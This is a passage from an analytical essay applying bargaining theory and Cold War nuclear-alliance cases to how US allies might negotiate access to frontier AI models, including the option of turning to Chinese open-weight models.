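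Subjects in this experiment could not leave early for a better offer and received their fallback only if bargaining failed. In theory, they should therefore split the difference, so that each extra unit of fallback adds half a unit to a person's share. Most subjects responded less than that. They made roughly full use of their position only when they could exchange proposals freely and one person's fallback was worth more than half the pie, so that an even split would have cost that person money. Even under such conditions, people do not always use their position fully. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which pairs negotiated face to face and signed their agreement together. Many split the money evenly, although one of the two could have had around 80% of it by refusing.

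In all the experiments, large alternatives change bargains more reliably than small ones, though the reasons may differ between experiments. If the cause is a norm of equal shares, that norm may not help an ally much. Officials bargaining for a country have less reason than two students in a room to be embarrassed by an unequal deal, and it isn't clear that anyone in Washington considers an equal split between the United States and the Netherlands fair.

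### What each side gets while the dispute lasts

Allies can quarrel for years without ending the alliance. A party's impasse payoff is what it gets while the dispute continues and nobody has left. In Muthoo's example, a woman selling her house can live in it while she haggles with the buyer, and the more she enjoys it, the less she needs to sell. Binmore and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that what matters during a strike is what each side receives while it goes on. The workers may have a strike fund, for instance, and the firm may have stock left to sell. Economists who study wages often start instead from what the workers could earn in other jobs.

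Suppose cooperation between the leader and the ally produces 100 a year. During a dispute, the ally gets 20 a year from older models and other suppliers, and the leader gets 40 from its remaining business, so the dispute wastes 40 a year. Neither side would accept less than it gets during the dispute. If they are equally patient, they split the other 40 equally, which gives the ally 40 and the leader 60.

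In 1950 the mathematician John Nash reached the same division by another method, choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Here each side gains 20 over its impasse payoff, for a product of 400. If the ally gained 15 and the leader 25, the product would be 375. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that as the pressure to agree becomes very small, the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution.

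The ally can now try to change the payoffs by withholding something the leader needs. Suppose this costs the ally 10 a year and the leader 30, so that each gets 10 during the dispute. The dispute then wastes 80 a year. Under the bargain, each side gets 10 plus half of that 80, so the ally's share rises from 40 to 50. If withholding instead costs the ally 20 and the leader only 10, the ally gets nothing during the dispute and the leader gets 30. The dispute then wastes 70, and the ally's share falls from 40 to 35.

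In general, withholding raises the ally's share by half the amount by which the leader's loss exceeds the ally's. If an embargo made the leader lose 30 and the ally lose 35, the ally's share would fall by 2.5.

Either side can prepare for such a contest. Muthoo recalls that Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before the government's fight with the miners' union, which made a strike less damaging to the government. A leader that expects an embargo can stockpile goods in advance, and an ally can find other customers for the goods it might withhold.

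The calculation assumes that the ally would keep withholding until the two sides agreed. But stopping would bring the ally an extra 10 a year in the first case and 20 in the second, so it might give up. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* analyses bargaining in which the parties' own choices determine what they get during a disagreement. If the parties are patient enough, such bargaining can have several outcomes, some with long, wasteful delays even though both sides know everything about each other. The expectation that the ally will persist can therefore matter as much as the size of the losses.

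Outside options and impasse payoffs also interact, because an ally gets the larger of what its outside option is worth and what its position during a dispute would bring, not their sum. If a weak position during a dispute would make an ally settle for 40, an outside option worth 45 would raise its share to 45. The same option would be useless to an ally that could already expect 50, and it would stop mattering to the first ally if that ally learned to withhold effectively and could get 50 that way.

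The leader can have a good outside option too. If it could secure 70 by replacing the ally, the ally would get at most 30, whatever happened during the dispute. Muthoo makes the same point about marriage. A wife who copes better than her husband with a cold, quarrelsome home will usually get her way, unless he would be happier divorced.

### Who makes the offers

These results seem to conflict with Powell's. In his later model, an ally with an option worth 0.73 gets 0.73, so a small option earns something. Under alternating offers, a small option earns nothing. The difference comes from who makes the offers, as the ally's share of a pie of 100 shows when neither side gets anything during a dispute and the leader has no outside option:

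| Ally's outside option | Leader makes all offers | The sides take turns | Splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

If the leader makes all the offers, any improvement in the ally's outside option raises the ally's share by the same amount. The right to make counter-offers adds 20 to the ally's share if its outside option is worth 30, but nothing if the option is worth 60.

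Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, tested a game in which a seller could pay 10 to create an outside option before the buyer made the only offer for dividing 100. The option was worth 25, 35 or 65, depending on the version. A purely selfish buyer would offer exactly that amount, or nothing to a seller without an option. Real buyers offered more than this, but the premium shrank as the option grew. A second experiment suggested that buyers saw creating an option as opportunistic when it was worth 65, but not when it was worth 25 or 35. Sellers who had passed up the chance of a 65 option also received more than those who had passed up a smaller one. An ally that builds a large alternative may thus lose some goodwill, though Morita and Servátka note that people acting for an organisation might react less strongly.

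In *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017) also studied single offers and found that both sides demanded gradually more as their own options improved. This fits the column for a leader that makes all the offers better than it fits the outside option principle, under which small options would have had no effect. Rejections became more likely when the two sides' options were very unequal. A leader that can set its own terms therefore risks insulting a real ally with an offer that a selfish one would accept.

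Withholding also loses most of its value when only the leader can make offers. An ally that can only say yes or no will accept anything slightly better than its own impasse payoff. In the earlier example, the ally would get 20 before it began withholding and only 10 while withholding, however much the leader suffered. The leader's losses help the ally only if the ally can propose terms for ending them.

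Binmore and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that a leader can really refuse to hear a counter-offer. A party may call its offer final, but the other side can ignore a bluff. A leader that gets 40 during a dispute would be foolish to turn down a counter-offer that brought it 55. It could bind itself, for instance with a law that only Congress could change, and Binmore and colleagues think that such commitments are overwhelmingly important where they are possible. The June directive was not such a commitment, since the government withdrew it within three weeks.

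Who makes the offers matters less if the leader barely needs the ally. Suppose the leader gets 75 during a dispute and the ally gets 20, and an agreement would add only 5 to their combined total. The ally gets 20 if the leader makes all the offers and 22.5 if they take turns. Powell's simpler rule is then nearly correct, and it will become more accurate as the leader comes to need its allies less.

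### Three ways a threat can work

An ally can improve its bargain by raising its own alternative, by hurting the leader during the dispute, or by slowing the leader's rise.

The ally can raise its alternative by improving what it would get after leaving or what it gets while the dispute lasts. When the ally can make counter-offers, a better exit helps only if leaving becomes better than the deal it already expects. A better payoff during the dispute helps straight away. If the ally in the earlier example got 30 during the dispute instead of 20, its share would rise from 40 to 45.

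Hurting the leader during the dispute works only if the leader loses more than the ally does and the ally can make counter-offers. The effect may also fade quickly, because the leader will look for other suppliers or customers.

Slowing the leader's rise protects the ally's position in later years. Suppose the leader now gets 40 during a dispute but will get 60 next year, because it will need the ally less. The ally's share would then fall from 40 to 30. If the ally could prevent the change, it would avoid losing 10 a year. A slower rise also lowers the leader's future lock-in payoff, which increases what the leader can credibly promise today. But if the ally accepts payment to stop slowing the leader, the rise resumes and the ally's position worsens again.

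An ally that aligns with China is mainly trying to improve its alternative to a deal with the United States. China's offer would have to be better than the deal the ally could expect from the United States, or the United States could ignore it. The move might also slow the United States' rise relative to China, if the ally's money and technology went to Chinese firms instead of American ones. These examples treat China's offer as fixed, but China would bargain too. Shaked showed that when three parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie and all must agree, any division can be an equilibrium, provided that a round of delay shrinks the pie by no more than half. In that case, the theory no longer predicts what the ally will get.

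Building frontier models would also improve the ally's outside option. A model as good as the American ones would make it easy to leave. A merely adequate one could still help during a dispute, because public services and companies could run on it until the two sides settled. The ally would need to have either model before the dispute began, since it could not train one in a few weeks.

Withholding inputs hurts the leader during the dispute. It can also slow the leader's rise if American firms need those inputs to expand, as with the machines that make advanced chips. Macron has suggested that France might stop buying American models, which would also hurt the leader during the dispute, through lost sales. But the lost sales would cost little while chips are scarce, and French companies would have to work with whatever models remained. If a boycott cost France 15 a year and the United States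 5, it would reduce France's share by 5.

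## What separates a threat from a bluff

Real governments have to guess what an ally could do and whether it would do it, though the examples so far have mostly assumed that both sides know. Suppose an ally threatens to move its public services from American models to open-weight ones unless it is assured access to the next frontier model. The answers to five questions determine what such a threat is worth.

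1. Can the ally do it? It would need enough computers, staff who can run the models, and contracts that let it leave.
2. Would it prefer doing it to giving in, once the leader had refused? If switching would bring the ally 30 and staying on the old terms would bring it 35, the threat is a bluff.
3. Does it hurt the leader enough? The leader will not pay more to prevent the switch than the switch would cost it.
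4. Does it take effect before the power shift? If the switch takes five years and the leader will need the ally's business for only two, the leader can wait.
5. Would the ally refrain if the leader met its demand? If the ally plans to switch anyway, the leader would be paying for nothing.

The last question matters because an ally that looks determined to switch whatever happens gives the leader no reason to make concessions. It is easy to overlook because a threat seems stronger the more determined the ally looks. The political scientist Brandon Yoder distinguishes coercive bargaining, in which states exaggerate how far their goals conflict to get more, from reassurance, in which they try to show that their goals are compatible. An ally that makes a threat has to do some of both.

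### When a doubtful threat still pays

A threat can earn a concession even if it is probably a bluff. Let q be the probability, in the leader's judgement, that the ally would carry out the threat. H is the harm this would cause the leader, and c is what the concession would cost it. A leader that refuses loses qH on average, and one that grants the concession loses c. The leader should therefore grant it if

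qH > c

Suppose the leader would lose 50 if the ally left (H = 50), and q is the probability that the ally would leave if refused. Giving up 5 to keep the ally makes sense when q is above 0.10, since 0.10 × 50 = 5. Giving up 40 makes sense only when q is above 0.80. A leader that was 85% sure the ally was bluffing should still make the smaller concession, because by refusing it would lose 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 on average.

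This rule applies to a demand that the leader can only accept or refuse. If the leader can make a counter-offer, H only limits how much the leader would concede.

An ally that doesn't know how seriously the leader takes it has to weigh the size of its demand against the chance of refusal. Suppose q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the ally gains as much from a concession as the leader loses. The leader will accept a demand for 40 a fifth of the time, which gives the ally 8 on average. A demand for 5 would succeed nine times out of ten but bring only 4.5 on average. The best demand is 25, which succeeds half the time and brings an average of 12.5. If the ally would also lose 10 in face from a refusal, it should ask for 20.

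A leader with many allies has to consider whether a concession to one will lead others to demand the same. If four others would, granting 5 to the first means giving up 25 in total, and q has to be above 0.50. Delay also raises the threshold for q. If the harm would arrive only after the leader had found other customers, H might be 20 instead of 50, and even a concession of 5 would require q above 0.25.

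The ally might also carry out the threat after getting what it asked for. If r is the probability of this, conceding costs the leader c + rH, and the rule becomes

(q − r)H > c

Suppose the leader thinks the ally is 80% likely to act if refused and 70% likely to act even if its demand is met. Conceding then lowers the chance of action by only 10 percentage points, so the leader should offer concessions worth at most 5, even though the ally very probably means what it says.

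### How allies make threats believable

An ally can spend money on its alternative before it makes the demand. Suppose building the alternative would cost 30 and be worth 25. The ally would not build it, and a leader that knew this would ignore the threat. Once the ally has spent 10, it needs only another 20 to get something worth 25, so it would go ahead.

Such spending can also show the leader which kind of ally it faces. Suppose a data centre costs 8, and the concession is worth 5 to the ally. An ally with real plans for the data centre might still get 6 in value from it after winning the concession, and so gain 3 overall. An ally that was bluffing would have no use for the building and would lose 3. A leader that sees the data centre being built therefore has reason to raise its estimate of q.

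But sunk costs can make the ally harder to stop. In the first example, the ally would have passed up the project at the start without being offered anything. After spending 10, it would gain 5 by finishing, so the leader has to offer more than 5 to stop it. If the leader refuses, the ally will finish the project and end up 5 worse off than if it had never begun.

Governments can also commit themselves publicly or by law, so that backing down would do them more harm. The ally that would get 30 by switching and 35 by giving in would normally give in. But if its prime minister has promised voters not to, and breaking the promise would reduce the ally's payoff by 10, then giving in is worth only 25 and the ally will switch. Macron's warning in June, which had no deadline, did little to make backing down harder.

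A public commitment can backfire by ruling out a compromise. Suppose the leader offers a deal worth 38, but the prime minister has promised to accept nothing less than the full demand. Breaking that promise would do political damage worth 10, which reduces the deal's value to 28, so the ally rejects it and switches for 30. A law that takes effect automatically creates a different problem, because parliament may not be able to stop it in time if the leader concedes.

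The ally can also carry out part of the threat, perhaps by moving one ministry to open-weight models. This proves that it can make the switch and shows the leader what the rest would be like. But it also gives the leader a warning and time to prepare, and if the ministry's work suffers, the larger threat will become less believable. The leader may also respond to the first step as if the ally had carried out the whole threat, as the United States did when South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant.

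### How the United States treated allies that could leave

The United States has bargained with weaker allies since the 1940s, so the record can show whether it gave more to those with better alternatives. *Promises under Pressure* (Blankenship 2018) studies how much the United States reassured its allies between 1950 and 2010, meaning what it did to convince them that help would come if another state attacked. Reassurance weakens the American bargaining position, because an ally that is sure of protection has less reason to contribute to it. Blankenship argues that the United States reassures allies anyway to keep them from seeking alternatives, such as nuclear weapons or an understanding with the Soviet Union.

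For each ally and year, Blankenship counted the president's public statements reaffirming the commitment to protect the ally, and added visits by the president and the secretary of state. The study tries to explain this reassurance by how able each ally was to leave, rather than by the threats it made, because an ally may threaten to leave precisely when it has had too little reassurance. It measures that ability by the size of the ally's economy, whether it had a working small-scale nuclear reactor, and how many alliances it had that did not include the United States.

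The main analysis covers about 1,350 ally-years and accounts for differences between regions and years. An ally whose economy was twice as large as another's received about 26% more statements and visits, and an ally with a reactor received about 56% more than one without. The evidence that other alliances helped was weaker, which is a reason for caution if an ally hopes to gain from a possible new partner instead of its own capacity. Blankenship does mention one case where such a threat worked. East Germany pressed a reluctant Soviet Union into building the Berlin Wall by threatening to move closer to China.

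Allies near important sea passages did not receive more reassurance, although losing them would have hurt the United States. Blankenship suggests that such allies already expected the United States to defend them. The result also fits bargaining theory, in which an ally gains no bargaining power from the damage its departure would cause unless it might actually leave.

These figures are correlations, and presidents visit countries with large economies for many reasons. Statements and visits also require few resources. But larger allies and those with nuclear capacity also hosted more American troops, which are expensive to station abroad.

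Blankenship separately measured allies' contributions by their military spending from 1960 to 2012. During the Cold War, the allies most exposed to attack spent about 92% more than the least exposed, after allowing for the size of their economies. Allies near important sea passages spent about 24% less than others. Allied spending grew faster after costly American wars, when a withdrawal seemed more likely, but fell by around 7% after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan and after Russia invaded Georgia. Fear of losing American protection seems to have affected spending more than the enemy's behaviour did.

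*The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, an excerpt from Blankenship's 2023 book published in The National Interest, argues that the United States avoids pressing allies to do more for their own defence when they could realistically become independent, because an ally that can defend itself depends less on Washington. In the early 1970s, Richard Nixon's administration did not push Japan to take on a much larger military role, even though its declared policy was that allies should do more for themselves. By contrast, Jimmy Carter persuaded South Korea to increase defence spending to 6% of its gross national product by raising the possibility that American troops would leave.

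If Washington came to see AI the same way, it would offer the best access to the allies closest to having an alternative, partly to discourage them from finishing it.

### When the leader can look elsewhere

*Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances* (Fang and Ramsay 2010) models a country, usually the United States, that proposes a joint action too expensive for any country to undertake alone. Suppose the action costs 1.2 and each participant gains 1 from it. The ally offers a contribution. The United States can accept it or pay to search for another partner, whose offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

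If the ally has offered 0.5, the United States has an even chance of finding a better offer, which would on average be 0.25 higher. The search is therefore worth 0.125, and the United States will search only if it costs less than that. In general, to prevent a search that costs s, the ally has to contribute

1 − √(2s)

When s is 0.125, the ally has to contribute 0.5. If searching becomes easier and s falls to 0.045, the ally has to contribute 0.7. If s is above 0.32, it can contribute just 0.2, which is barely enough to make the action worthwhile for the United States.

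When s is below about 0.03, the ally would have to contribute more than 0.75. It does better to offer less and hope that the United States finds no other partner, so the partnership may break up.

As in the earlier models, an alternative can matter even if nobody uses it. Fang and Ramsay use this to explain why the European members of NATO took on more of the military burden in the 1970s and less in the 1980s. Relations between the United States and the communist powers improved in the 1970s, so Washington could more easily work with countries outside the alliance. Blankenship's results suggest another cause, the allies' fear of an American withdrawal after the Vietnam War. Both happened in the same years, and spending figures alone cannot separate their effects.

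Under the model, H, the harm from losing an ally, would be small if the United States could easily replace that ally's contribution. Fang and Ramsay only briefly discuss an ally with its own outside option, which they expect to bargain better and contribute less. They also consider a country that could carry out the action alone, which would have all the bargaining power and could keep all the gains from cooperation. A country leading in AI would be in nearly that position if it could develop and use its systems without a particular ally.

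### West Germany and the bomb

Nuclear weapons were the clearest alternative to American protection during the Cold War. Of 27 states under that protection, 12 explored or pursued their own bomb, according to a count by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy cited in Miller (2016), *Article Review 50*.

West Germany promised never to produce nuclear weapons when it joined NATO in 1955. That year its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, declared that the country could not remain an "atomic protectorate" indefinitely. His government later cooperated secretly with France on nuclear work. In 1961 his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, hinted that other countries might follow Britain and France in getting the bomb if the United States did not share control of its own weapons. Blankenship concludes that West German leaders were deliberately ambiguous, which let them raise American fears without starting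 an open programme that might have provoked the Soviet Union.

Washington had reasons to take the prospect of a nuclear-armed West Germany seriously. More countries with nuclear weapons meant more ways for a war to start by accident. The Soviet Union might have attacked West Germany to stop it from getting them, and West Germany would have been harder to influence once it had them. H was therefore large, and even a low q could justify some concessions.

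West Germany won real but limited concessions. The United States proposed a NATO nuclear force, the Multilateral Force, in which West Germany would take part and Washington would keep a veto. John F. Kennedy privately called it a façade, and it never came into being. West Germany instead got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where it could learn about and discuss American nuclear strategy but not control any weapons. Kennedy also promised to keep six American divisions in West Germany to get it to sign the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. When West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, it received a public statement that the American commitment to NATO still held.

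These promises came with threats. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that to keep an ally from building a bomb, a protector may have to threaten to abandon it as well as guarantee its security. In 1962 Kennedy told a French minister that if France and West Germany continued on their course, the United States would like nothing better than to leave Europe, and he made similar threats to Adenauer. Later, to get West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American officials warned that the Soviet Union might attack a country that was building a bomb and had lost American support. West Germany gave way both times. It also agreed in 1961 and 1963 to buy American arms, in deals worth over $1 billion, to offset the cost of keeping American troops there.

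Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019) find in *The Shadow of Exit from NATO* that the alliance already faced the threat of American departure in its early years.

An ally's threat to defy the United States was more believable if the ally could do without American protection. West Germany had the industry to build a bomb, and doing so would have alarmed the United States. But if the United States had refused its demands, West Germany would have had little reason to go ahead, because American troops might have left before the bomb was ready, with Soviet forces just across the border. Kennedy recognised that he had much less power over France, which was further from Soviet forces and already had nuclear weapons.

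It is less clear how much reassurance West Germany needed. Miller points out that the country showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons after President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, even though the troops remained. He also asks why allies began nuclear programmes if they could expect the United States to punish them, and suggests that Washington had no firm reputation for doing so until the 1970s.

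### South Korea's failed plutonium deal

South Korea's case began in 1970, when Nixon announced, without consulting its government, that one of the American divisions there would leave. By 1972 the number of American troops had fallen from around 60,000 to around 40,000. President Park Chung-hee decided in November 1971 to pursue nuclear weapons, and his government arranged to buy the means of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, including a French plant.

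The United States discovered these deals in late 1974, after an Indian nuclear test made it look more closely at other countries. Park made the threat public in June 1975, when he told American journalists that South Korea could build nuclear weapons and would have to start if it lost the protection of American ones.

American officials first warned that they might cancel help for South Korea's civilian nuclear industry. When that failed, they told the government in December 1975 that the "whole range of security and political relationships" was at risk unless it gave up the plant it was buying from France. South Korea cancelled the deal the next month. It depended on the United States for trade, investment and nuclear fuel as well as defence, and North Korea was a far more immediate danger than a gradual American withdrawal.

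Park still gained some assurances. In August 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the South Koreans to expect no basic change in American troop numbers for five years. He had already said publicly that the United States had nuclear weapons in the country, and hinted that it might use them if North Korea attacked. In 1976 the United States and South Korea began large annual military exercises, and President Gerald Ford ordered that no more troops leave without his explicit approval.

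Blankenship shows that American officials saw continued protection as a way to discourage the nuclear programme. But after South Vietnam fell in April 1975, the United States had reason to reassure its other Asian allies whatever Park did. Ford had also promised Park in November 1974 to keep the troops in place, before the dispute over the plant came to a head. The nuclear threat probably strengthened these assurances, but it cannot account for all of them. They were also fragile, since Carter soon planned to withdraw every American soldier.

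Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, offers a general explanation of when such threats work, based on South Korea, North Korea and Japan. Japan pressed for the return of Okinawa by threatening to keep its civilian nuclear programme free of restrictions. Volpe argues that a country's threat to build a bomb isn't believable when it has barely begun, and that a country close to finishing has to do much more to show that it would stop. He finds that the best position is in between, when a country can produce the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb.

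The extended rule, (q − r)H > c, gives the same pattern. The probabilities below are invented, and H is 50.

| Stage of the programme | Chance the ally acts if refused (q) | Chance it acts even if paid (r) | Most the leader should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early plans | 0.10 | 0 | 5 |
| Able to produce the material | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Weapon nearly complete | 0.90 | 0.70 | 10 |

South Korea never got its plant, so it gave up the threat before the point at which Volpe would expect that threat to be worth most.

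### What carries over to AI

An ally that can build something valuable may gain from that ability before it has built anything, and it may gain more by being vague than by announcing a plan. Its protector can also respond through other parts of the relationship. In August 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, stopped intelligence cooperation with Britain to make it support American positions on trade and defence costs within the European Community. Britain soon changed course. Access to a frontier model gives similar leverage, because the protector can withdraw it overnight and restore it just as quickly. But such pressure has limits. Under Ford, American officials considered reducing nuclear and intelligence cooperation to prevent British defence cuts, and Britain made the cuts anyway.

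American allies would still depend on American protection even if they built their own frontier AI models. A West German bomb might eventually have replaced some of that protection. A Japanese or German frontier model would help with cyberdefence and perhaps with drones, but it would not replace American troops or nuclear weapons. An ally that broke with the United States over AI would therefore remain exposed to the kind of threat that made West Germany and South Korea give way.

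An allied frontier model would probably also harm the United States less than an allied nuclear bomb. Officials in the 1960s feared that an allied bomb could lead to nuclear war. An allied model would take customers from American companies, and thieves might steal it or criminals misuse it, but few officials would see it as a comparable danger. This could change if governments come to regard the most capable models mainly as weapons. The June ban suggests that some American officials already lean toward that view.

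An ally would also find it harder to show restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons. South Korea could cancel a particular plutonium plant, and the United States could see that it had. A data centre that could train a frontier model can also serve hospitals and banks, and its engineers keep their skills after a project ends. An ally could promise not to train such a model, but it could resume that project more easily than it could build a plutonium plant from scratch.

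A bomb also stays useful for decades, even if other countries build better ones, which makes it a lasting option in the terms used earlier. A frontier model is a fading option because it can fall behind within months unless its owner pays to train a successor.

The nuclear cases are least useful on timing. West Germany's economy had grown rapidly since 1945, and by the 1960s the country depended less on the United States. It could wait while its ability to build a bomb grew. South Korea feared that American troops would leave, not that the United States was becoming too strong to need it. An ally falling behind in AI faces a different deadline, because a model that takes five years to build may be finished after the leader has stopped caring whether the ally has one.

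## Aligning with China

An ally that wants to do without American frontier models can turn only to China, the one other country that makes anything comparable. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, built a plan on this fact in a 2026 essay about middle powers. The essay assumes that American companies will probably be the first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that this would leave other countries far behind. But the United States cannot be sure of beating China, so it needs help from countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought wants these countries to give that help and to insist in return on getting frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on access for their armed forces comparable to that of the American military.

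If Washington accepted Britain's help but refused it access to frontier AI, Britain could do little about it. Forethought therefore wants allies to have an alternative, and calls China "the only other game in town for frontier AI". If China offered access and the United States did not, an ally would have no reason to keep sending chips to America or to support it abroad. Ultimately, allies would have to threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today, and that the plan works only if the alternative is credible.

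Aligning with China fails if Chinese AI is too weak to replace what the ally would lose, if Beijing will not share it reliably, or if breaking with Washington would hurt the ally more than going without the best models.

### What China could supply

Chinese developers make good models but have too few computers to run them on. GLM-5.2, from the start-up Z.ai, came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a figure that puts open models in general five to twelve months behind proprietary ones on standard tests. A South Korean ministry counted 59 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Brookings'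 *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

The gap in computing is wider. Fuest estimates that the United States has five times China's share of the world's AI infrastructure, and the difference in spending suggests that this gap may grow. Private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese total, according to figures Brookings takes from the 2026 Stanford AI Index. However, the Chinese total leaves out much state-directed funding.

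China's shortage of computing power limits what it could offer an American ally. A Chinese company that served Japanese hospitals or German carmakers from its own data centres would have less capacity left for customers at home. The company could more easily hand over a model's weights, the trained parameters, and let the ally run the model itself. But allied data centres rely heavily on chips from the American company Nvidia, so the ally would still depend on the United States for hardware.

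Chinese developers also depend on the United States for two things that became harder to get in late 2026. They train their models on the answers of better American ones, a practice called distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic have become more effective at preventing. They also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and since 19 November a US rule has required licences for large-scale access to these. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. Safeguards against distillation helped to delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

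An ally that relies on a Chinese developer could fall considerably further behind if the developer releases models less often. Suppose that each new Chinese model matches the best American model of six months earlier. If the developer releases a new model every six months, the ally is on average nine months behind the best American models. If it releases one once a year, the ally is on average twelve months behind, and eighteen months behind just before each release. The ally could reduce the delay by switching between Chinese developers that release models at different times. Chinese companies are also getting better performance from smaller models. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

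### Whether Beijing would guarantee access

The Chinese government has also begun to treat its best models as a national asset. The Straits Times reported that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Companies already have to register such exports while the ministry considers the final rules. As the ministry explains in Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026), a Chinese company would generally need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to let foreigners use the model through an app or an API, which sends requests to the company's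 own servers. Companies that publish a model's weights would get a licence automatically, and technology that is already public is exempt. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

These rules are fairly permissive, but strictest where allies most need help. The restricted technologies include AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities, the ability that made allies want Mythos. The ministry also plans to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, so an ally could import older systems freely but might need permission for the newest ones. An ally could use the newest models through the API without a licence, but its data would go to servers in China, and Beijing could end the service as suddenly as Washington did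 in June.

The ministry promises extra support for technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. This promise is the closest Beijing has come to a guarantee, but it gives members no right to any particular model. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power that expects AI to decide wars will withhold its frontier systems from third countries. China might therefore share less as its models improve.

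An ally that changed sides would face the commitment problem again, with China as the stronger partner. It would lose some of the bargaining power it had from being able to choose between the two powers, because Washington might not take it back, and Beijing would know this. The Netherlands or South Korea could ask for a lot at first, because China is short of computing and they could help to supply it. But Dutch machines would help China to make its own chips, after which it would need the Netherlands less. The benefits of alignment might then fade quickly, like the option worth 0.73 in the earlier example, rather than last like the one worth 4, as the ally had hoped.

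The ally could make this less risky by supplying chips in instalments, so that China would have a reason to keep its side of the bargain. It could also ask for model weights in return. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An ally with a working copy wouldn't need to trust any promise about that model, though it would still need China's goodwill to get the next one.

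### Using Chinese models without changing sides

An ally can get much of this benefit without leaving the alliance. Its government can download a Chinese open-weight model, test it and keep it running on its own computers without signing anything or asking Beijing for permission.

Washington could hardly call an ally disloyal for downloading Chinese open-weight models, because it had not banned American companies from using them. As of mid-October, it had also not put the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A government panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In October, however, the United States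 ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing protested (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*). Washington might ask allied governments to stop using it too.

Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback in case access to proprietary ones ends. How good that fallback is depends on the frontier premium, the difference in value between the best American model and the fallback. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to an ally, and a Chinese model it already runs is worth 85. The ally would lose 15 without the American model, so it should give up at most 15 to keep it. If the premium rises to 70, the fallback is worth only 30, and Washington could ask for concessions worth up to 70.

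The fallback improves what the ally gets if negotiations fail, without punishing the United States. But the ally's hospitals and ministries could not all switch on the day of a cut-off, so the ally has to set up the model beforehand.

An ally cannot count on the premium staying small. In the high-premium scenario that Winter-Levy and colleagues call "Chokepoint World", American systems pull ahead of Chinese ones because more computing brings dramatic gains, American developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The delays at Z.ai and the new rule on overseas computing are small steps in that direction. An ally that stored Chinese weights in 2026 could still run them in 2028, but by then the best American models might be far better. Washington would be most likely to ration access in this scenario, when the ally's fallback would be least valuable.

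Chinese models are also less useful where an interruption would do the most harm. Brookings expects regulators, security services and insurers to reject some Chinese systems in hospitals, power grids and telecommunications, whatever they cost. A downloaded model on an isolated network is safer than a service run from China, because nobody in China can switch it off or read its data. But testers may still miss hidden flaws in the model, so a cautious government might use it for paperwork but not in the power grid.

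### What an ally would lose

Fully realigning with China would put an ally's military protection at risk. Japan wants that protection largely because of China, so it would be asking for help from the country it fears. European allies worry more about Russia, which is a founding member of China's AI organisation. China would have to offer such countries much more than AI models to make up for what they would give up.

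American export rules would also be an obstacle. They already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The November rule makes it harder for an ally to rent out data centres full of Nvidia chips to Chinese developers. The United States could also restrict the ally's own supply of chips. Brookings expects such threats even if middle powers merely pool their resources to become less dependent, so an ally that joined China should expect harsher ones.

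Voters and parliaments might also resist aligning with China. France's initial opposition to the EU joining an American-led AI group shows that an allied government can dislike depending on Washington, but that dislike need not become support for China. Macron responded to the June ban by promising more money for French AI.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues for national AI strategies. It describes deliberate alignment with either the United States or China as the most coherent path for many middle powers, because they would otherwise spread limited resources over too many partners. For a country that already relies on American troops and chips, this is mostly an argument for staying aligned with the United States.

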